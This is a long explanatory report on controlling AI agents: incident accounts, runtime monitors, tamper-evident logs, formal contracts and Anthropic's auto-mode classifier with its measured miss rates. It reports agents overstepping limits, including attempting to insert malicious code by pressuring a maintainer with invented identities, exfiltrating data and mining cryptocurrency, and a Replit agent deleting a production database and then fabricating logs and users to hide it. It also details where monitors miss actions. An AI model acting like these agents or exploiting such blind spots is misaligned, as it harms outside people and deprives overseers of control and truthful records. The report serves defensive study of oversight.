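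OpenAI has since changed the rule for that decision. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the activity. Now they must pause it after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has reduced network access from its research systems, and in August it was developing tools to halt test runs across the company.

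### The British institute's own tests

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, agents that AISI was testing began to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a problem in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the simulation, across 10 of the runs.

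In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

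AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no sandbox failed. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, stressed these permissive conditions in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

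The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection took up to three days because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs. The security team would have had much less to notice if the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection.

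Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 runs with that model. This share is not a reliable failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's sustained effort. The share could be quite different in a repeat of the same test.

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By October 1 it had introduced real-time monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access, and was able to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

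### A training run and a deleted database

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba reported an earlier case in *Let It Flow*, a paper on training an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an intruder. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's tool calls, although none of its tasks required mining.

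The limits on the agent's network access had failed, and the firewall detected the resulting traffic. A firewall shows only which machine sent the traffic, so without the training records the researchers might have kept looking for an intruder. Their response included training data meant to teach the model to behave more safely.

In the best-known case from ordinary use, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Ng and colleagues write that the agent also created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, discovered the loss while working with the agent, which wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

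The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had the access it needed to delete the database, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed it. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

### The survey of 52 incidents

Individual cases cannot show which safeguards matter most often, so Ng and colleagues surveyed 52 incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They gathered publicly reported cases from research papers, security companies, news stories and incident databases, and sorted them by the main type of attack. They then judged from the public record whether layered controls around the model could have blocked or contained each one.

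They classed 40 cases as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining case, Meta's CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy, mainly to the model's own goals. The controls that would prevent these incidents could be input filters, permission checks, output filters, sandboxes or monitors, so the 40 cases can't all be counted as evidence for runtime monitoring.

The judgement is also weaker than it appears, because Ng and colleagues asked whether a functioning control would have prevented the harm, and a functioning sandbox prevents escapes by definition. The Hugging Face incident, which came too late for the survey, would count as preventable by a sandbox, even though it happened in one. People who know how an incident unfolded can nearly always name a rule that would have stopped it, but they don't have to show that anyone would have written the rule beforehand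 or tolerated its false alarms.

Limited public records add to the problem. Ng and colleagues discuss a disputed case in which, according to press reports, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent try to delete and recreate part of a cloud service, and a 13-hour disruption followed. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. Which safeguard could have prevented the disruption depends on whose account is right.

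The survey also does not support a comparison between controls around the model and training. Ng and colleagues judged whether such controls could have prevented each incident, but better training might have prevented many of the same incidents. They present the results as a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each case. The survey is useful as a list of ways deployed systems have gone wrong, but the figure of 40 out of 52 should carry very little weight.

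### Failures of isolation and operations

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro case resembles what several security writers say about the incidents of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the models pursued the objectives they were given, and that the environments meant to contain them were less reliable than expected. In SecurityBrief UK, Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the firm Secure, calls "standard cyber hygiene done well" the strongest response to cases like AISI's.

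People's security decisions contributed to these incidents. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for a service that could reach the internet, AISI had deliberately opened internet access, and Replit's agent could delete a live database. Tighter access would have prevented at least some of the harm in each case, whatever the agent was inclined to do. People's decisions also best explain what went wrong with the June 27 warning, since the alert arrived but staff did not handle it properly. Another monitor would not have helped much if staff had treated its alerts the same way.

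But isolation cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with the same access behaved differently, and some read the message board and did not act on it. The large drop that OpenAI measured with Codex's harness and instructions also suggests that the agents' conduct depended on more than their isolation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

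Isolation also depends on software, and these agents found software flaws that the makers did not know about. OpenAI believed it had closed the way out in early July. An operator who does not monitor a barrier learns that it has failed only from the damage. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

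The security writers are probably right that the first fix is to remove access an agent does not need. This is easier and more dependable than recognising every misuse of that access. But the deployment agent has to be able to change the company's servers to do its job, so someone still has to check how it uses the access it keeps.

### Incidents that nobody found

These cases are a poor sample of such incidents because somebody noticed each of them. An outage, an anonymity network, a burst of mining traffic and a missing database are all conspicuous. If the deployment agent used the billing key once and the deployment then worked, nothing so conspicuous would happen.

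The number of known incidents is roughly the true number multiplied by the share that people detect and disclose. Four known cases could mean five in total if that share is 80%, or 400 if it is 1%. Case reports don't show what the share is. They also come disproportionately from organisations that investigate thoroughly and choose to publish, so a company with no reported incidents may have looked less hard.

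Early misconduct can go unrecognised. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents first wrote a file to the shared service on April 20, about three months before the company stopped the tests. The chronology also records agents writing to Hugging Face on May 26, during unrelated research work, more than six weeks before the main attack. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

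To estimate how many incidents go unnoticed, an operator has to examine runs that raised no alarm. AISI did this for one test, reviewing all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. But it chose that test because it had already triggered an alert, so the result cannot be generalized to its other tests. A random sample of ordinary runs would be more informative, if the records are detailed enough to show what the agent did.

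## Recording what agents do and enforcing written rules

Suppose the deployment agent used the billing key and the deployment worked. A reviewer can discover this later only if the records show which key the agent presented. An entry that reads "ran the deployment script, no errors" does not show it. To enforce a written rule against using other services' keys, the monitor needs the same information before the server receives the key.

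### What a record contains

Ng and colleagues define a run as a sequence of events. Each event has a type, a time, a payload that holds the details, and a hash, a short code that helps reveal later changes. The types include tool calls and their results, files the agent reads or writes, shell commands, screenshots, human approvals and messages from the model. Approvals need particular care because approval of one message does not cover a different message to someone else. When an agent sends a message, Ng and colleagues want the record to include the recipient, the text, a hash of each attachment and a link to the approval.

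Their events have no separate field for identity. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, attach an agent identifier to every event. Investigators need this identifier once several agents share a machine. In the deployment example, they also need to know whose credential the agent used, because the agent, the command and the server may all be expected, and only the key shows that the agent logged in as the billing service.

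No single component can record all of this:

| Where recording happens | What it can show about the deployment run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The call "run the deployment script", its result and any approval | What the script does while it runs |
| Operating system | The script opens the configuration file and contacts a server | What an encrypted request contains |
| Proxy that handles requests before encryption | The address, the type of request and the key | Work that stays on the machine |
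| The server that receives the request | A login by the billing service | Which agent and task lay behind it |

Investigators often have to combine these records, as Alibaba's researchers did to explain their firewall's alerts.

Many agent products already record some of the data needed for monitoring. Ng and colleagues checked the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 capture tool outputs, 9 capture file changes and 7 keep a structured log. They did not check whether the systems record network traffic or credentials, so it is unclear how many of the 12 could reveal that an agent had used the wrong credential.

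The agent must not be able to change the record. Replit's agent reportedly produced false logs after deleting the database, and an agent might also delete a log just to free disk space. The harness or a separate service should therefore write the record, using an account the agent cannot use. Ideally, the storage accepts new entries but lets no one edit old ones.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and with a good function nobody can find a second text with the same code in practice. In a hash chain, the code for each event also depends on the code before it:

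h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})

Here e_i is the event, H is the hash function and h_{i-1} is the previous event's hash. Ng and colleagues define the event as including its own hash, which would make the formula circular, so e_i must mean only the type, time and payload. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

In the following example, someone later rewrites the second event to hide the use of the billing key. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

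| Event | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the configuration file | 8f2c | Unchanged | 8f2c |
| 2 | Agent presents the billing key | 41d9 | Agent presents the deployment key | b703 |
| 3 | Deployment succeeds | e65a | Unchanged | 19ce |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets b703 for the second event but finds 41d9 in the log, so the auditor knows that something has changed. If the forger also replaces 41d9 with b703, the mismatch moves to the third event, because its hash depends on the second event's hash.

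A forger who can write to the whole log can also recompute every later hash in almost no time. The auditor therefore needs a copy of a later hash, such as e65a, somewhere the forger cannot reach. A hash chain makes forging a run as hard as forging the verifier, as Ng and colleagues claim, only if such a copy exists.

Even then, the chain cannot prove that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the harness wrote them. If the harness never recorded the second event, the chain links the first event directly to the third and every hash matches. The hashes also match if the harness copied the agent's own description of the key into the log and that description was false.

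Finding an event missing from an agent's log requires a second, independent record. If the server recorded a login by the billing service at 14:02 and the agent's log has nothing at that time, someone can investigate.

### A rule with two states

A monitor can enforce a written rule by comparing each proposed action with the run so far and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden sequence. It can track the relevant history with an automaton, which consists of a few states and a table of moves between them, so it does not need to reread the whole log each time.

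Take the rule "after reading a secret, send nothing outside the company". Two states are enough:

| Current state | Agent wants to read a secret | Agent wants to send something outside | Agent wants to do anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow, and change the state to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The deployment agent first reads the error log, which contains no secrets. It then downloads a software library from a public website, and the monitor allows the request even though it goes outside the company. Next, the agent opens the configuration file with the billing key in it, and the state changes. When the agent tries to download the same library from the same website again, the monitor blocks the request.

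The refusal follows the rule but is probably unnecessary, since a request for a library need not contain the key. It also hampers the agent, which has to read configuration files to do its job and cannot download anything afterwards. Tracking where the contents of each message came from, as Tether does for files, would allow a narrower rule.

The rule also fails to stop the misuse in the example. If the agent presents the billing key to one of the company's own servers, the monitor allows it because nothing leaves the company. Stopping this requires another rule, such as "present only credentials that belong to your own service". The monitor can enforce that rule without remembering earlier actions, but it needs an accurate list of which credential belongs to which service.

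### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A violation of a safety property is complete at a definite moment. For example, if a rule forbids sending messages after reading a secret, an agent that has read a secret breaks the rule when it sends a message, and nothing it does later can change that.

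A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and a monitor can't identify a moment during the run when it has been violated. Suppose the policy is "the agent will eventually tell its user that it found a key". After 10,000 tool calls without a message, the agent could still send one on the next call. The lack of a message therefore never justifies halting the run, and halting would prevent the agent from sending one.

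Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property. A monitor can enforce "no more than 50 tool calls before the agent tells its user" by refusing the 51st call. This stops the agent from continuing without telling its user, but it can't make the agent send the message.

Basin (2012) summarises two requirements in Schneider's result. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run. The first requirement explains why the two-state rule refuses some harmless messages. The company wants the agent to send nothing that reveals the key, but whether a message reveals the key depends on what the agent would have sent if the key had been different, and a single run cannot show this. The monitor therefore enforces a stricter rule that it can check.

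A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but that is not always enough, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. Suppose a rule requires the agent to cancel a temporary credential within ten minutes. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot keep the deadline from passing, and halting the agent would leave the credential valid.

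### Monitors that change actions

Some monitors can add or delay actions as well as refuse them. Such a monitor can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, it could cancel any temporary credentials the agent left active at the end of a run. If the agent has to update two systems together, the monitor could hold the first update until the agent proposes the second, then release both. But because the monitor acts on the company's systems, it needs its own access to them and can do damage if it has a fault.

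David and colleagues use two conditions from earlier research to judge whether a monitor enforces a policy. A monitor is sound if every run complies with the policy after the monitor has acted on it, and transparent if it leaves runs that already complied unchanged. The definition includes transparency because a monitor that refuses every action is sound but useless.

Changing an agent's action can work better than blocking it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. If the call would break a rule about the order of actions, Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and a measure of task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests covered retail and airline tasks, where the rules are unusually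 clear, but they show that enforcement need not make an agent less useful.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing rules that a monitor can enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the deployment agent might look like this:

```
rule @other_service_key
trigger present_credential
check !belongs_to_own_service
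enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger makes the monitor evaluate the rule whenever the agent is about to present a credential. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true if the credential belongs to another service. In that case, the monitor asks the user whether to proceed. AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider. The engineer still has to write the small program behind "belongs_to_own_service", which is most of the difficulty.

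To test AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% (333 of 364) after excluding the 58 programs in two categories that did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Most of the remaining misses came from one category, in which the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless on review, so about one alert in six was false.

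Results were clearer for other agents. With the rules in place, an agent controlling a robot arm carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios. Each check took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25 seconds on average. At that speed, 100 checks would add about 0.3 seconds, not counting time spent waiting for a user to answer.

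Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. Their results therefore show that people can turn a harm they know about into a fairly reliable rule that doesn't take much compute to enforce, but they provide little evidence about harms that nobody has described.

Having a model write the rules reduced the work but left gaps. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky programs. For the robot arm, they caught only 71% of the hazardous actions, though about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Some rules covered only the files named in the examples, and one banned all pouring, even watering a plant. Current models would probably write better rules than o1, but they would still have to guess what a vague request was meant to cover.

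### Alignment contracts

In May 2026 David and colleagues proposed a more formal approach for agents that test the security of computer systems. Such an agent has to do things to a client's systems that would be illegal anywhere else. Their alignment contract sets out where the agent may act and what it may do there.

In their main example, a client allows an agent to test every address under example.com using only two types of web request that read information. The agent may make at most 10,000 requests and may send its report only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor approves an action only if it passes all five of these checks:

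- The target is within the agreed scope.
- The contract allows this type of action.
- The contract does not expressly forbid it.
- The action keeps the run within its budgets.
- Any information it discloses goes to a permitted recipient.

The budget check uses the history of the run. If cost(e) is the cost of the new action e and B is the limit, the monitor requires

cost(e) + cost(e_1) + … + cost(e_n) ≤ B

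where e_1 to e_n are the actions it has already allowed. Under the example contract, the 10,000th request passes this check and the 10,001st fails.

At one point in the example, the agent requests a page under example.com. The monitor allows the request because its target is in scope, but the server redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor then blocks the agent's request to follow the redirect because the new address belongs to a different domain.

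David and colleagues prove that the actions the monitor allows always comply with the contract, whatever the agent proposes. An empty run complies. If a run complies so far, the monitor either refuses the next action, which leaves the run unchanged, or allows it because it passed all five checks, so the run still complies. They checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even for a model that is trying to break the contract.

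The guarantee holds only if the monitor observes every relevant effect. Each effect must reach the monitor as a correctly described event before it happens, and must not happen if the monitor refuses it. The proof does not establish this for a particular system, so whoever installs the monitor has to. The guarantee also does not cover information carried in the content or timing of permitted actions, or mistakes in the contract.

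The monitor can only enforce rules about details included in the description of an event. In the example contract, a network event includes the destination and request type but not the credential. If the server is in scope and the request type is permitted, the monitor will let the deployment agent use the billing key to log in as the billing service. The proof still holds, because the run complied with the contract. To prevent the login, an engineer would have to add the credential to the event and write a condition about it.

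A company can combine a contract for one project with a contract for the whole organisation. The combined contract permits only what both permit and takes the lower of each pair of budgets. If both contracts measure costs and disclosures the same way, a run that complies with the combined contract also complies with both originals.

Vetting tools in advance cannot replace runtime checks. No procedure can decide in every case whether a tool written in a general-purpose programming language will ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. David and colleagues have not measured how well contracts work in practice, so the case for them depends on the proof and on whether companies can meet its conditions.

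### Harms that nobody wrote down

A rule based on a fixed check always gives the same result for the same action and history. The monitor can report which rule an action broke, and an engineer can run a new rule on old records to see how much ordinary work it would have blocked. Instructions in ordinary language are more ambiguous. For example, an instruction to test example.com doesn't settle whether the agent may test a page that another company hosts under that name, but someone has to decide this when writing the contract.

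Someone also has to foresee a harm to write a rule against it. Suppose the deployment agent may restart any of the company's ten servers. If it restarts all ten at once, the service goes down, even though the company permitted each restart. A rule allowing only one restart at a time would prevent this, but an engineer has to think of it before the outage. The problem grows when several agents work together. In Wu and Gong's example, the research agent's log entry and the marketing agent's email each look proper, so a monitor that follows only one of the agents would not detect a forbidden sequence.

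Even when someone has foreseen a harm, the requirement meant to prevent it can lose its meaning when a model translates it into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. These were not safety rules and the models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would do. But the gap matters because a monitor will enforce a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning without giving an error message, and the company will believe it is protected.

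A monitor can also gain rules after something goes wrong. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that has an agent write a new rule after an incident to prevent a repeat. In tests on three types of agent, this worked more than 95% of the time. However, the harm has to happen once before the agent writes a rule against it. The rules are also written in ordinary language and interpreted by a model, so they are less predictable than a fixed check.

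### The advice against checking only single actions

Dantas and colleagues give companies good advice in telling them not to rely on blocking unsafe actions one at a time, but their main evidence for it is weak. It comes from an experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). A checker stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues conclude that an agent whose unsafe route is blocked will look for another one.

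Sah and colleagues had two small open models act as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In some runs, the same model also served as a checker that could send an action back for revision. The table compares runs without a checker to runs in which the checker had the company's rules.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no checker | Tasks completed, with checker | Completed without a violation, no checker | Completed without a violation, with checker |
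|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Agents almost never completed a task safely even when nothing blocked them, so blocking cannot explain the low figures. If anything, the checker helped slightly. The agents were also poor at the tasks themselves. Among runs with a checker, those with a refusal but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with no refusals or errors. Refusals alone therefore seem to have reduced success only slightly.

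The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B's work for the shop, where nearly every completed task still contained a violation. Most violations involved information the agent had not obtained from the customer or the shop's records, and these also occurred without a checker. The checker was bad at tracing where information came from, which probably explains why it let most violations through even though it stopped so many forbidden actions. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that refuses any identifier missing from the run's earlier results. This is a written rule about the history of a run, much like the two-state automaton, so their experiment partly supports written rules.

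The checker also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, because it called a model for every action. Fixed rules like AgentSpec's don't need those calls and take milliseconds.

Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty because it rests on one study in one narrow setting. Agent-C, which they also cover, is evidence against it, as is OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, in which the agent found a safer way to continue after most refusals. The claim that blocked agents generally look for another unsafe route needs much better evidence.

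The better reason for the advice is that stopping bad actions does not get a task done. Schneider's result already implies this. A monitor that refused every credential would prevent all misuse of the billing key, but no deployment would succeed. Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together, as with the ten servers. Dantas and colleagues therefore want rules that cover whole plans, checks on where data came from, and human approval when the stakes are high. They still prefer monitoring during the run to checking a plan beforehand, since most agents decide what to do as they go. Some of the monitors they cover also estimate the chance of a violation a few steps ahead.

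They also recommend measuring the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. By that measure, a run of the deployment agent succeeds only if the deployment works and the agent never uses the billing key.

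## Using a second model to approve or block each action

A written rule against using other services' credentials will stop the deployment agent from using the billing key, even when the user has just written "use the billing key for now, finance has agreed". The command is the same whether or not the user wants it run. Xiao and colleagues write that incidents with agents are hard to detect partly because whether an action is harmful often depends on intent and context, not on a fixed boundary.

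A language model can read a user's request and judge whether an action falls within it, which is useful because an engineer cannot list every way a user might give permission. Anthropic and OpenAI now both use a model to review actions that a person used to approve. Anthropic's version, auto mode in Claude Code, has the most published measurements. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default.

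### One tool call in auto mode

Suppose a user asks the deployment agent, running in auto mode, to fix the failing deployment. The agent opens the error log and searches the code. The tools for this cannot change anything, so they are on a fixed allowlist and run without a check. Users can add rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode disables any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The agent then edits a script in the project folder, which also needs no check.

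Next, the agent proposes a command that presents the billing key to a server. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder all go to the classifier, a language model with a long fixed prompt. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier in March 2026. The classifier is prompted to judge what a command would do, however it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the contents of the script.

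The classifier compares the command with more than twenty block rules, including rules against irreversible deletion, switching off logs, searching for usable credentials and skipping review on shared systems. It then considers a few exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists, and finally what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

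The model does this in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the command runs.

The user asked for a working deployment and never mentioned billing, so the second stage should block the command. But the classifier does not receive the contents of the configuration file, which identify the key's owner. Unless the command or an earlier tool call reveals the owner, the classifier has to decide without that information. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results protects the classifier from text planted in them. Without those results, the classifier also cannot check where the agent found a name or number the user never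 gave.

When an action is refused, the agent receives the reason. It is also instructed to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends.

Anthropic has since added hard denials, a return to something like fixed rules, for the most damaging actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier should never approve these actions, even at the user's request, so a user who wants one has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

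Auto mode also uses a separate detector to scan tool results for planted instructions. If the detector finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the results. When an agent gives part of its work to a second agent, the classifier checks the task at the handover, because the second agent's only "user" is the first agent and every task it receives would look authorised. The classifier also reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back to the first.

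### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

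Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can only remove blocks. It removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but it also allows about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The limit of twenty refusals shows why Anthropic accepts that trade. With the first stage alone, wrong refusals would use up the limit after about 235 harmless calls on average, so a long task would keep stopping for the user. With both stages, the limit would last for about 5,000 harmless calls.

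The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", matters most for security. It is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases. Even if the 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be roughly 9% to 30%.

The 52 actions are also not a random sample. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the ones that are also hard for a classifier to detect. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a narrower range, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to leaks like the ones Anthropic generated.

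In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). Both the agent and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The classifier is therefore weakest at judging what the user authorised, and that judgement is the main reason for using a model.

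Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it perform worse on the overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer harmful actions than any other version, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages, even though it misreads some of them.

### Requests that leave room for doubt

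*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) describes an independent April 2026 test of this weakness. The researchers wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits often were not. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. They worked out in advance exactly which targets the user had authorised in each request.

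The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81%), partly because it exempts some kinds of action from the classifier. These exempt actions made up 93 of the 253, including 51 of the unauthorised ones. The classifier also did badly on the actions it judged, allowing 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocking 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%).

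Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. One of their four task types, deleting old stored files, also accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that type, auto mode's miss rate would still have been 64%.

The classifier's limited information probably explains many of these errors. A command that cancels one named job looks routine, and the evidence that the job belongs to a colleague is in a tool result the classifier never receives. Since the April version, which Ji and colleagues' figures describe, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

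### People and the classifier on the same commands

These error rates are worse than a careful reviewer's, but most users do not review carefully. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, since most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

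Anthropic tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not what was being evaluated. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

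The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
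| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both for every command would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Supplementing the classifier with a person who reviews this way would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only some of the missed commands, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six. Prompting people less often would help, but probably not enough.

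The 89% probably overstates how well the classifier would perform in real work. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real overeager action looks like a sensible next step. They were also unrelated to the task, so the classifier was less likely to mistake something in the user's request for permission. The study gives no figure for how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because blocking every command would have scored 100%.

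The testers' 13.6% may also be inaccurate. A developer on a familiar project would recognise the name of a production server and would have something to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The gap is 75 percentage points, so moderate errors in either direction would not change which did better.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone would put more serious accidents in the manual group. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the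 software company Gusto who switches to manual approval when changing live infrastructure.

### GuardAgent and Safiron

Researchers built model-based guards for agents before auto mode existed. The models were much weaker then, so the measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but the designs differ in useful ways.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a model to turn an organisation's written requirements into a short program, which then checked the agent's action. The tests covered 316 requests to an agent that searches hospital records, where nurses, for example, may not open the diagnosis database, and 200 web tasks under six rules, such as no car hire without a driving licence. With four underlying models, GuardAgent judged 98.4% to 99.1% of the hospital requests and 83.5% to 93.0% of the web tasks correctly. When the same models judged directly, without writing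 a program, they got 92.1% to 98.4% of the hospital requests and 76.5% to 82.5% of the web tasks right.

GuardAgent made some large errors that its accuracy scores don't show. In the worst case, with one model, it missed 31 of the 100 forbidden web tasks. Xiang and colleagues say that it never interfered with permitted work, but their figures for another model imply that it refused 14 of 100 permitted web tasks.

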